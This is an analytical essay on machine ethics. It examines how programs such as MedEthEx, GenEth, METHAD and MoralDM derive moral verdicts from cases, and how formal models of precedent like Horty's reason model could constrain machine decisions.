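In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson propose guiding such machines by explicit principles on which ethicists agree, and keeping them from deciding where there is no consensus. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they add that not every dilemma is a matter of life and death, and that machine ethics can be worthwhile without resolving all of them. Their position is closer to McLaren's than it first appears, since both leave contested cases to people. But a machine may already be at work when a contested case arises. Its designers can program it to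 call a person, but if nobody answers in time, its default behavior will settle the case.

Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, take up the philosopher Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, which helps to classify all these systems. An implicit ethical agent has no internal representation of ethics and behaves acceptably because its designers built it to do so. A cash machine that reliably pays out the right amount is an example, and Bench-Capon's agents are close to this type. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide what to do. The Andersons want to build explicit agents.

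TRUTH-TELLER and SIROCCO don't fit either description well. Unlike a cash machine, they explicitly represent reasons, principles and provisions of a code, but they don't choose or carry out any action. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* observes that early work on explicit moral reasoning concentrated on decision support, and these two programs are examples of it. Adding a verdict to the output wouldn't be enough to make either one an explicit ethical agent, because a machine acting alone would also have to notice the relevant facts itself, which both programs leave to a person.

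## What did programs that gave verdicts learn from cases?

A machine that has to act needs a way to use cases people have already judged to reach a verdict on a new one. Some programs extract a principle from the judged cases and apply it. Others learn to classify cases without a stated principle, or reuse the verdict from a similar solved case. In all of these approaches, people supply the original verdicts, and researchers test the program by checking whether it agrees with people. The results therefore depend heavily on who those people were and how many of the test cases were really new.

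### Four patients and a principle

Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen first tried to program utilitarianism. Their program JEREMY took estimates of how pleasant each action would be for each person affected and how likely that was, then recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was easy, but most ethicists think the theory permits too much, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

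Anderson and colleagues turned instead to Ross's prima facie duties. Ross gives no procedure except intuition for settling conflicts between duties. The researchers object that this lets people rationalise whatever they want to do by declaring the convenient duty the most important, so they decided to learn a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

The result was MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that the health worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

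The program considers three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient has been misinformed, can't afford the treatment or has an irrational fear of it.

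In one training case, long-standing religious beliefs lead a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for harm, +2 for good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Ethicists consider accepting correct, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting and gets −4, −4 and +3. It treats the other three training cases the same way.

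| What the patient refuses, and why | Correct action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
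| safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No fixed positive weights for the duties fit both the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case, so the simpler method of adding up the weighted differences can't work. If the weights are *h*, *g* and *a*, the chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* − 2*a* > 0, so *h* + *g* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic case requires −4*h* − 4*g* + 3*a* > 0, so *a* must be greater than 4/3 of *h* + *g*.

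The Andersons and Armen therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program gets the four correct judgements and also their reversals, in which the wrong action comes first. It starts with a rule that ranks every action above every other, then tightens the rule until it covers all the correct judgements and none of the reversals. MedEthEx's final rule ranks one action above another if the differences between them satisfy at least one of four clauses:

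1. Autonomy is at least 3.
2. Harm is at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
4. Good is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

For this dilemma, the clauses form a principle that a person can read. A health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.

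Suppose a woman with a deep cut refuses an injection against infection because needles terrify her. The injection would probably prevent some harm but wouldn't otherwise improve her life, and her fear means that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. Trying again to persuade her scores +1 for preventing harm, 0 for improving her life and −1 for respecting her autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives 2, 0 and −2, which satisfies the third clause. Subtracting the first from the second gives −2, 0 and 2, which satisfies no clause, so the verdict is to try again.

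### How much did four cases teach it?

Accounts of MedEthEx put the number of cases at either 729 or 18. The larger number counts every combination of three differences that each run from −4 to +4 (9 × 9 × 9), but most of these can't occur in this dilemma. The treatment can prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it can bring no benefit, some benefit or a large one. The refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. MedEthEx was trained on four of them, and the Andersons and Armen report that the principle it learned also gives the right answer in the other 14.

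The program learned from four examples and got all 14 remaining cases right, but most of the 14 were easy. If a doctor should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do less harm. This settles eight of the cases, and similar reasoning from the other three examples settles four more. In the last two, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's life.

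The woman who fears needles is one of these two, and her case matters a great deal. Anderson and colleagues say that the principle supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to do them good. But a rule that treats harm and benefit alike fits the four training cases just as well. This rule assigns one point for some harm or some benefit and two for severe harm or a large benefit. The doctor should try again if a refusal that isn't fully autonomous puts at least two points at stake. One point is at stake for the virus patient, and two each for the cancer patient and the man with the growth. Only one is at stake for the woman, so under this rule the doctor should accept her refusal.

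The training cases are no better evidence for MedEthEx's rule than for this one. The program left benefit out of its third clause because its learning method is biased towards restricting as few duties as possible. The project's judges agreed with the result, which is some support for Ross, but that support comes from their opinion of patients like this woman, not from anything the program learned from its examples.

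Those judgments came from a book on surrogate decision-making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. A perfect score therefore shows that a short rule can summarise their views on 18 kinds of patient. The rule is useful because critics can examine it, but the score isn't independent evidence that those views are right.

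### GenEth and the swerving driver

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, but its successor GenEth, described in Anderson and Anderson (2014), starts with none. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, naming the relevant features of each and the preferable action. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes them or describe an existing feature in finer degrees. Casuists distinguish cases in much the same way, but GenEth records the distinction in a form that applies to later cases.

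The Andersons' view of principles is close to the opposite of McLaren's. McLaren doubted that anyone could define the engineers' principles intensionally. The Andersons think that defining the preferable actions extensionally would take an impossibly long list, and that a rule can replace the list because the preference depends on a few features.

GenEth's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave her in control. Leaving her in control and taking over differ only by 2 points of respect for her autonomy. GenEth can separate this judgement from its reversal by requiring only that the difference in autonomy be at least −1.

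In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over is 2 points better for staying in lane and 2 points worse for autonomy. The first condition would wrongly rank leaving the driver alone above taking over, so GenEth narrows it by also requiring that the difference for staying in lane be at least −1. To cover the second case, GenEth then adds a separate clause that applies whenever an action is at least 1 point better for staying in lane.

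After six cases, the rule has five clauses. Under three of them, a single advantage is enough to make an action preferable: staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm to people. The other two cover speeding and when to leave the driver alone. In one of the six cases, a driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, and the car correctly lets her speed.

But suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of her lane to miss him. Taking control would pull the car back, which is better for staying in lane, so the first clause makes it preferable. Leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so another clause makes that preferable. GenEth treats two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other under some clause, so the rule would rank keeping to the lane and sparing the child equally.

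The Andersons say that a principle based on so few cases won't cover everything a driver might do, and that more cases would refine it. An ethicist could correct this principle by adding the swerve as a case. But someone has to think of that case first, and nothing in the principle shows when it has gone beyond what its examples support.

### What the five ethicists agreed with

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which measures how often ethicists' answers to multiple-choice questions about dilemmas match the program's. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

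One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program in all 28 answers. The other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. In every dilemma, a majority of the five sided with the program.

About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program. An outside ethicist's answers to these show whether the consensus behind the training exists, but not whether the principle works on new cases. The other 40% do test that, though some were close to training cases. For example, one training case has a driver braking for a bale of hay with another car close behind, and one of the new questions simply removes the other car. The overall figure of 88% combines both sets of questions, so it doesn't separately measure how well the principle works on new cases.

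The Andersons think they could improve the result by rewording the test to point more clearly to the relevant features. This might remove some misunderstandings, but it could also raise the score by telling the ethicists what to consider. The test partly needs to establish whether they would have picked out the same features themselves.

The most contested topic was refused treatment, MedEthEx's dilemma. The Andersons had chosen medical ethics for MedEthEx partly because experts agree more there than in other areas of applied ethics. Eight years later, they explained the disagreement by saying that the topic is ethically sensitive and that people are less likely to use an autonomous system for it. Both statements may be true, but the second test weakens the claim that MedEthEx's answers reflected a settled consensus.

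Anderson and Anderson also built a prototype that acts on its verdicts, using a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. Someone in charge of the patient's care enters how much harm missing a dose could do and how many hours that harm would take. As the hours pass, the robot raises the scores at stake, until the principle ranks reminding the patient above leaving him in peace. This is a sensible way for a simple principle to respond to changing circumstances, provided the caregiver enters the right numbers.

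### An adviser for the hospital

MedEthEx covers only refusals of treatment, and none of its 18 cases includes a treatment that might hurt the patient. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that covers a much wider range of dilemmas, including abortion, consent by minors, advance directives and futile treatment. METHAD is based on three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources.

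METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which people choose what each node means. It has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. The user enters facts such as the patient's capacity to decide, the likely gain in life expectancy and the risk of side effects. These feed into nodes for the principles. At every step, each node adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Once the numbers settle, an output near 1 is a strong recommendation for the intervention, and one near 0 is a strong recommendation against it.

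A genetic algorithm set the weights. It starts with many random sets of weights. It then keeps those whose outputs are closest to the expected answers, combines them and makes occasional random changes, repeating this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

The database had only 69 cases, so Meier and colleagues split it three times into two thirds for training and one third for testing. METHAD agreed with the expected answer in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The test result, roughly 17 out of 23 cases, is the one that matters for new patients. Always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question would match the expected answer at least half the time.

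METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Its output in favour of treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of its examples, a large medical benefit with few side effects had been a good reason to treat, and it had not learned that a refusal can override this. Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive.

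MedEthEx gives the right answer for these patients because, under its first clause, full autonomy decides the case regardless of the other scores. METHAD isn't a plain weighted sum, but it has a difficulty similar to the one that made the Andersons reject fixed weights. Meier and colleagues avoided rules because clinical cases are often not clear-cut, and a rule that covered all the interacting factors would be long and convoluted. Their program handles seven categories of case, but it could recommend forcing treatment on a competent adult, which is a worse mistake than having a doctor ask a patient once more.

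The expected answers came from published collections of cases. Where a collection gave no solution, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees' decisions aren't morally objective, and they describe the goal as replicating the advice that committees typically give. The 75% figure is therefore an estimate of how well METHAD predicts committees' decisions, based partly on the team's own predictions of those decisions.

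### Jack, Jill and the violinist

METHAD and the Andersons' programs start from a list of duties that people supplied. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network without such a list. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) uses it to examine moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles.

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy reject both strict rules like "never kill" and contributory standards, which hold that a feature always counts in favour of an action, or always against it, even if other features can outweigh it. For a particularist, the pleasure an action gives someone may count for it when he is enjoying a meal and against it when he is enjoying another's pain. Critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong if there were no general standards to learn. Dancy suggested that neural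 networks might show how, by generalising from old cases to new ones without using any standards.

Guarini's network classifies short descriptions in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions may also include motives and consequences. "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, and so is letting someone die out of revenge. Killing in self-defence to protect innocent people is permissible when it saves many innocent lives.

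The network reads a description one phrase at a time. Eight input units receive the current phrase, and 24 hidden units combine it with a stored copy of their previous state, so that by the last phrase they represent the whole case. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. Training adjusts the strength of the network's connections until its answers match the ones Guarini chose, without giving it a principle. The network also gave plausible answers to a variety of cases that were not in its training set.

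To find out how it did this, Guarini treated the activity of the 24 hidden units as a position in a 24-dimensional space and plotted 326 training and test cases. The permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides of zero along the direction in which the cases varied most. This is not very surprising, since the output unit can classify the cases correctly only if the hidden units separate the two groups.

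A more informative result came from an example by the philosopher Judith Thomson. You wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, whose admirers kidnapped you to keep him alive. He will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, then a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people agree that you may walk away but reject the conclusion about abortion, because they regard walking away as letting someone die and abortion as killing. Guarini trained the network to reproduce their view that you may let someone die to become free of an imposed burden, but may not kill someone for the same reason.

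Guarini then examined a harder case, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, in line with its training. Yet in the hidden space, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the centre of a group while allowing for how widely the group spreads in each direction.

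His explanation is that features such as freedom from an imposed burden had appeared in many permissible cases, so they pulled this case towards the permissible ones. The killing outweighed them only at the last step, between the hidden units and the output. If so, the network behaves as though it had learned contributory standards that nobody stated. That is awkward for Dancy's suggestion, because the network was supposed to manage without standards.

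A particularist could reply that the training cases made this likely. If freedom from a burden counts in favour of an action throughout the examples, a network will tend to learn to treat it that way. A better test would be to train a network on cases where the same feature, such as pleasure, counts for an action in some contexts and against it in others. Given enough examples, a network could learn that too, and its hidden space might then look much less like a set of standards. Guarini's result shows that learning without stated principles can produce something like principles, but it doesn't show that such learning has to.

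He chose the training verdicts to imitate people who hold a particular view, and other choices would have produced a different network, so he didn't offer the network's agreement with those verdicts as evidence about abortion. He was interested in how such people change their minds. Someone who judges a case differently from similar cases may be open to an argument from analogy. If she admits that two cases are alike and still judges them differently, she should explain why.

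The network can't give that explanation or detect when one is needed. Guarini suggests that another process could use the hidden space for case-based reasoning. In earlier work, he had concluded that revising what one has learned requires principles, because a machine that could never reassess its initial training would be safe only if its designers had made no moral mistakes. Delphi, a language model trained on a huge number of moral judgements by ordinary people, later raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

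### Copying the verdict of a similar case

MoralDM is the closest of these programs to the casuists' method, because it keeps its solved cases and compares new ones with them directly. Morteza Dehghani, Emmett Tomai, Kenneth Forbus and Matthew Klenk presented it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). They wanted to model how people make moral decisions, including decisions that don't produce the best outcome.

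MoralDM combines rules with analogy. Its rules reflect psychological research on sacred values, such as human life, which many people refuse to trade for other goods. When no sacred value is at stake, MoralDM chooses the action with the greater benefit. When one is at stake, it gives less weight to the size of the benefit and is more inclined to avoid causing harm by acting.

For example, suppose a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp where 100 people will otherwise starve. Redirecting it to another camp would save 1,000 people instead, but many people are unwilling to take food from those who were about to receive it. MoralDM's rules can reproduce this reluctance by treating the difference between 100 and 1,000 as unimportant once lives are at stake on both sides.

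The analogies use a structure-mapping program, which matches things by the roles they play rather than how they look. Suppose that in a solved case, an official could send a town's only supply of vaccine to a larger town, and most people thought he shouldn't. In both this case and the convoy case, someone can divert a scarce supply from a smaller group to a larger one, and the smaller group will die as a result. The program can match the convoy to the vaccine and the first camp to the first town, then apply the same decision to leave things as they are. The rules and the analogies can each supply an answer when the other fails.

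Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM on scenarios from published psychology experiments. A language component translated simplified English versions into formal descriptions, which left the researchers less room to tailor a description to produce the right answer. MoralDM reproduced the participants' typical choices, and its performance improved as it accumulated solved cases.

The original program compared each new case with every stored one, which would take too long with a large case base. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015), Joseph Blass and Forbus extended it with a faster, two-stage retrieval method like SIROCCO's. They also investigated generalisations, which merge similar cases and keep what they have in common. A generalisation of the convoy and the vaccine would leave out the trucks and the towns and keep the diverted supply. New cases can still be compared with a generalisation,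 but it is closer than a single case to a principle like the Andersons'.

MoralDM was scored on its agreement with the participants in the experiments, which is the right test for a model of human psychology but a poor test of whether the verdicts are correct. Psychologists often describe the preference for harmful inaction over less harmful action as a bias, and a program that faithfully reproduces people's judgements will reproduce it too. If redirecting the convoy is right, MoralDM scores higher when it matches the participants' wrong verdict.

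### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons would keep machines from making decisions where ethicists disagree. This policy is the most developed answer to the worry that the people who judge a program's cases might be mistaken, and it doesn't assume that ethicists are always right. The Andersons expect consensus in the areas where people will use autonomous machines, because they think it is easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. If ethicists disagree about a case, GenEth can help show whether they see different features in it, disagree about how strongly those features are present, or weigh them differently.

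This is a reasonable policy for a robot that reminds people to take their pills. Somebody has to decide how it behaves, and a rule that experts have discussed is probably better than whatever a programmer happens to choose.

But experts sometimes agree because they share an outlook. A program trained on the engineering society's views before 1978 would have learned to condemn competitive bidding. Five ethicists, one of them from the project, are a small group to represent a profession, let alone the patients and drivers the results will affect.

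The policy also has a problem that better experts wouldn't fix. Ethicists agree about particular cases, but the machine acts on a principle that covers many cases they never considered. The Andersons call its verdicts on these cases provisional, but a robot on its rounds will carry them out just as it would well-supported ones. In the example of the swerving driver, the principle ranks the two actions equally, although no ethicist would hesitate to put the child first.

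One way to close the gap would be to let the machine decide only when a judged case settles the new one. For example, if it was right to accept the religious patient's refusal of a life-saving drug, it is also right to accept an equally autonomous refusal of a less important drug, because every difference between the two cases makes accepting easier to justify. Lawyers call this kind of argument *a fortiori*, and formal theories of precedent use it to define when a past decision binds a later one. If it could decide only by such arguments, MedEthEx would still answer 16 of its 18 cases and would refer the case of the woman who fears needles to a person. The car would also have no verdict on the swerve and would leave the driver in control, which happens to save the child.

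## When does a past decision settle a new case?

An a fortiori argument can't settle the case of the woman who fears needles. In the closest training case, chemotherapy would both prevent harm to a cancer patient and improve his life, whereas her injection would only prevent harm. MedEthEx recorded the ethicists' judgement that his doctor should try again to change his mind, but not their reason for it. If they had added that preventing harm was enough by itself, their decision would have applied to her too.

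Courts usually do give reasons, and an influential formal account of precedent, the philosopher John Horty's (2025) reason model, depends on them. It is a theory of precedential constraint, that is, of when past decisions require a particular decision in a new case. Like the programs that followed HYPO, it describes cases by their factors.

### What a decision ranks

When people decide a case for a reason, they rank that reason above the considerations on the other side. In Case 89-7, the one about the apartment building, the board ranked the danger to the tenants above the engineer's promise of confidentiality. It didn't rank the danger above considerations that were absent from the case.

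Ilaria Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out the model in a series of definitions:

- A *fact situation* X is the set of factors present in a case. Each factor favours one of two sides, such as telling or keeping silent.
- A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same side. It holds in X if X contains all of them.
- A *rule* U → s states that reason U supports a decision for side s. Other reasons can override it.
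- A *case* c = ⟨X, U → s, s⟩ consists of the facts, the rule and the outcome. U must hold in X.
- The case ranks a reason W for the winning side above a reason V for the losing side, written V <c W, if and only if V ⊆ X and U ⊆ W.
- A case base Γ ranks W above V, written V <Γ W, if at least one of its cases does. It is *inconsistent* if it also ranks V above W for some such pair.
- If Γ is consistent, one may decide a new situation X for side s on the basis of U if and only if Γ ∪ {⟨X, U → s, s⟩} is consistent too.

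The ranking's first condition, V ⊆ X, limits it to opposing factors that were present in the decided case. The second, U ⊆ W, extends it to any reason that includes the original one, because more factors on the winning side can only strengthen that reason. TRUTH-TELLER ranked reasons by labels such as trust and duty, but this ranking comes entirely from people's past decisions.

### Maria's case in three variants

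Maria, the engineer who found the sprinklers shut off, had also promised confidentiality. An encoder might list two factors for telling in Case 89-7 (danger to people and a breach of safety codes) and one for silence (the promise), and record the danger as the board's reason. The table shows what the model would then allow in several versions of Maria's case.

| Past cases | For telling | For silence | Permissible decisions |
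|---|---|---|---|
| 89-7 | danger, rejected warning | promise | tell |
| 89-7 | danger, rejected warning | promise, repair due | either |
| 89-7 and an opinion that conflicts with it | danger | promise | either |
| 89-7 and an opinion that conflicts with it | danger, rejected warning | promise | tell |

The first row is Maria's original story, assuming no regulation requires sprinklers in her warehouse. The only reason for silence is the promise, so a decision for silence would rank {promise} above {danger}. Case 89-7 already ranks {danger} above {promise}, so Maria must tell the fire authority.

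An a fortiori argument would have left Maria's case open. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats a fortiori reasoning as the special case of the reason model in which the deciding reason includes every factor on the winning side. The engineer in Case 89-7 had two reasons to speak, the danger and a breach of the codes, so the board would have ranked only {danger, breach} above {promise}. Maria's case has no breach, so the precedent settles it only if the encoder reads the board as relying on the danger alone.

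In the second row, the owner tells Maria that an electrician will have the sprinklers working by morning. The board never compared danger with {promise, repair due}, so neither a decision to tell nor a decision for silence on those two grounds would contradict an earlier decision. But a decision for silence has to cite the repair, because silence based on the promise alone would still contradict Case 89-7.

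Whatever someone decides becomes a precedent. If they choose silence, {promise, repair due} will outrank {danger, rejected warning} from then on. *AA-RM Wrestling* (Rigoni 2021) points out that new combinations of reasons become rarer as decisions accumulate, so later judges have less freedom.

It seems right to leave the second version open, because a repair in the morning matters. But the model doesn't test whether a new factor is important enough to make a difference, so it would treat any other new factor the same way. If the list of factors for silence included "the client is an old friend", friendship would free Maria from the precedent just as the repair does.

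*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) raises a similar problem for a fortiori reasoning in law. With 26 factors there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case, so it is far too easy to avoid following a precedent by pointing to some difference. The reason model helps, but much of the problem remains. The paper's remedy is to apply precedents separately to each issue within a case. Some issues have only two factors, which give four possible descriptions, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle them all. I doubt this would help Maria much, because her problem is a single conflict between two duties.

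### When the past decisions conflict

The third variant adds an invented opinion to the case base. In it, an engineer who had promised confidentiality knew of a danger and knew that a repair was due. The board told him to keep quiet, but cited only the promise. The opinion therefore ranks {promise} above {danger}, so the case base is inconsistent before Maria's problem arises.

Conflicts between precedents are a serious problem for a simple a fortiori rule. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a trade secret example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case and another requires a decision for the defendant. Horty's original definition doesn't apply to an inconsistent case base. If we applied it anyway, it would forbid every decision, since adding another case can't remove the conflict.

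Canavotto develops a solution that Horty had sketched, allowing any decision that adds no new inconsistency. A decision for silence conflicts with a past decision to tell if the reason for that past decision also holds in the new case and the past facts included the reason now offered for silence. If no past decision conflicts in this way, silence is permissible. If one does, silence is permissible only if a past decision for silence rested on the same reason or part of it, even though at least all the factors that now favor telling were present.

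A case base that contains a contradiction can still settle some cases. When an engineer has only a danger and a promise to consider, Case 89-7 supports telling and the invented opinion supports silence. She may do either, because each choice only repeats a conflict already in the case base. In Maria's case, the owner has also rejected her warning, which didn't happen in the invented opinion. Silence would create a new conflict by ranking {promise} above {danger, rejected warning}, so she must tell.

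Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible under this version of the model, so two opposite decisions are never both required. The check is also practical because it needs at most two comparisons for each past case, even though the number of pairs of opposing reasons doubles with every additional factor. For the engineering board's roughly 650 opinions, that would be at most about 1,300 comparisons.

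None of this shows which of the conflicting opinions was mistaken. Courts have some ways to disregard a precedent, and *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds them to a formal model by recording the date of each case and the hierarchy of courts. The model can then stop treating a decision as binding if a court has overruled it or made it in ignorance of binding law. NSPE uses dates for a similar purpose when it warns about opinions from before 1980.

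### Teaching a machine one decision at a time

Canavotto and Horty propose giving machines norms in this way. Writing a complete set of norms by hand is difficult, and a trained network may give good answers without anyone knowing what it has learned. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes a hybrid approach in which a body of norms grows out of decisions about particular cases, as the common law does. One possible application is a robot childminder. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues 2023) lists the project as joint work by Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit.

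Suppose a girl asks such a robot childminder whether she can cycle to a friend's house at dusk. The robot has no precedent, so it asks her mother, who says yes because the girl has a bicycle lamp. The next evening it is also raining, and her father says no because of the rain and the poor light together. The robot can now answer by itself when she asks on a dry evening or on another wet one. If there is ice on the road, it has to ask a parent again.

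The parents only had to consider situations that came up, without writing a theory of safe cycling. They also didn't have to agree on everything. The father may think a lamp is never enough at dusk, but he can't reverse the mother's decision, only add to it when the facts are different. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty similarly describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons from many separate decisions. The parents' ranking may be one that neither of them would have chosen, and it might have been different if the father had been at home on the first evening.

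The model guarantees that the robot's actions won't add any contradiction to the parents' decisions if it acts alone only when the precedents leave one permissible answer. When the precedents leave both answers open, the robot can detect this and ask.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that the parents were right. If the board had decided in Case 89-7 that the engineer should stay silent because of the promise, its opinion would have been just as consistent. Another engineer who made the same promise and then found the same danger would have to keep quiet, and the model would reject a decision to warn people as a contradiction.

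The list of factors can also be wrong. Each factor in the model always favours the same side, like the contributory standards that particularists reject. Rigoni mentions a lawsuit over careless driving as a case where this fails. A lower speed normally helps the defendant, but below some point driving slowly is dangerous too. A designer can add a separate factor for very slow driving, but only after noticing the problem.

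Another method estimates from judged cases how much each reason weighs. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports at least 95% accuracy for this method under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80% when the training data cover only a small share of the possible cases. The method can also handle inconsistent judgements, and it could settle many cases that precedents leave open. But at 80% accuracy one answer in five is wrong, and the childminder could have referred some of those cases to a parent.

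### Do real decisions fit the model?

Only data can show whether records of real decisions are consistent enough for such a model. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues treat the training data of a machine-learning system as a case base. Each record is a case, its label is the outcome, and its features are dimensions, which can favour an outcome to different degrees. A past case forces its outcome on a new case if the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension.

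One example is judging the risk that a convict will reoffend. Being younger, having more prior offences and being male all count towards high risk. If the case base contains a 45-year-old man with four prior offences whom someone judged to be high risk, it forces the same judgement about a 40-year-old man with five. It doesn't force that judgement about a 50-year-old man with five, because he is older than the man in the earlier case. One could argue that the extra offence makes up for the extra years, and the method allows for this with a relation that states which differences compensate for which others. But someone has to supply that relation, which takes much of the judgement that the comparison was supposed to provide.

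Real data could violate the model, and a few odd labels can cause many conflicts. For example, if a 30-year-old man with ten offences is labelled "low risk", his record conflicts with that of every older man with fewer offences who is labelled "high risk".

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues report in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), a reprinted abstract of their 2024 journal article, that they wrote software to compute with the theory and evaluated it on a series of datasets. They found that the theory describes some types of dataset better than others, so a designer would have to check the fit in each new domain. Because these datasets record outcomes but not the reasons for them, such tests can assess a fortiori reasoning but not how well the full reason model would fit.

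*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* measures how many past cases tie as the best precedent to cite for a decision. Under an earlier definition of "best", the averages in three datasets were 82, 76 and 106, too many to make a useful explanation. Van Woerkom and colleagues changed the definition to prefer precedents with the fewest unfavourable differences, and then those with the most exact matches. The averages fell to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6, few enough for a person to read. This reduction doesn't show that the data are consistent or the decisions correct.

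### Does comparing cases do without rules?

In the reason model, every decided case contains a rule, even though people sometimes present comparing cases as an alternative to following rules. The rule in Case 89-7 is that an engineer should tell the authorities if people are in danger. Unlike the rules that casuists criticise, it allows exceptions that nobody has to list in advance.

Horty shows that two accounts of precedent are equivalent. In one, later courts follow the rule of a past case but may narrow it, as long as the narrower rule still gives the old outcome in the old case. In the other, they respect the past case's ranking of reasons. Maria's second variant shows why the two agree. A later board could narrow the rule to "tell if people are in danger, unless you promised confidentiality and a repair is due". It couldn't make the promise alone an exception, because that would reverse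 Case 89-7. The ranking also forbids letting the promise alone outweigh the danger.

Katharina Stevens defends an account based on analogy, which Rigoni compares with the reason model. In her account, a judge maps the precedent and the new case onto each other instead of extracting a rule from the precedent and applying it to the new case. The precedent binds if everything the earlier court treated as decisive in its opinion has a counterpart in the new case, and no legally relevant difference counts against following it.

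Rigoni uses a contract example to examine how much Stevens's account differs from the reason model. A minor who looked like an adult signed a contract, the other party never asked his age, and the court let him cancel it. In a new case, the facts are the same except that the minor looks very young. A simple measure of similarity would count his appearance as a difference between the cases, although it strengthens his claim. Stevens therefore lets a difference defeat a precedent only if it opposes the earlier outcome. But that requires deciding which side each feature favours, so Rigoni argues that Stevens's features work very much like the reason model's factors.

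Some of the dispute is about words. Rigoni notes that almost any model of reasoning is "rule-based" in some sense, and that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed in 1998 how to convert case-based representations into rules with exceptions. He concludes that the better account depends on one's purpose and assumptions about law. For ethics, I think this equivalence undermines the claim that comparing cases removes the need for rules, but not the weaker claim that it removes the need for *exceptionless* rules.

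The two accounts still differ in how a case is described. In the reason model, someone lists Maria's factors before comparing her case with any precedent. In Stevens's account, the comparison can change the description. Reading about the tenants in Case 89-7, Maria might realise that the warehouse workers also cannot find out about the danger, and decide that this matters. A program that starts with a fixed list of factors would miss this, although noticing new factors is one of the main benefits that casuists expect from comparing cases.

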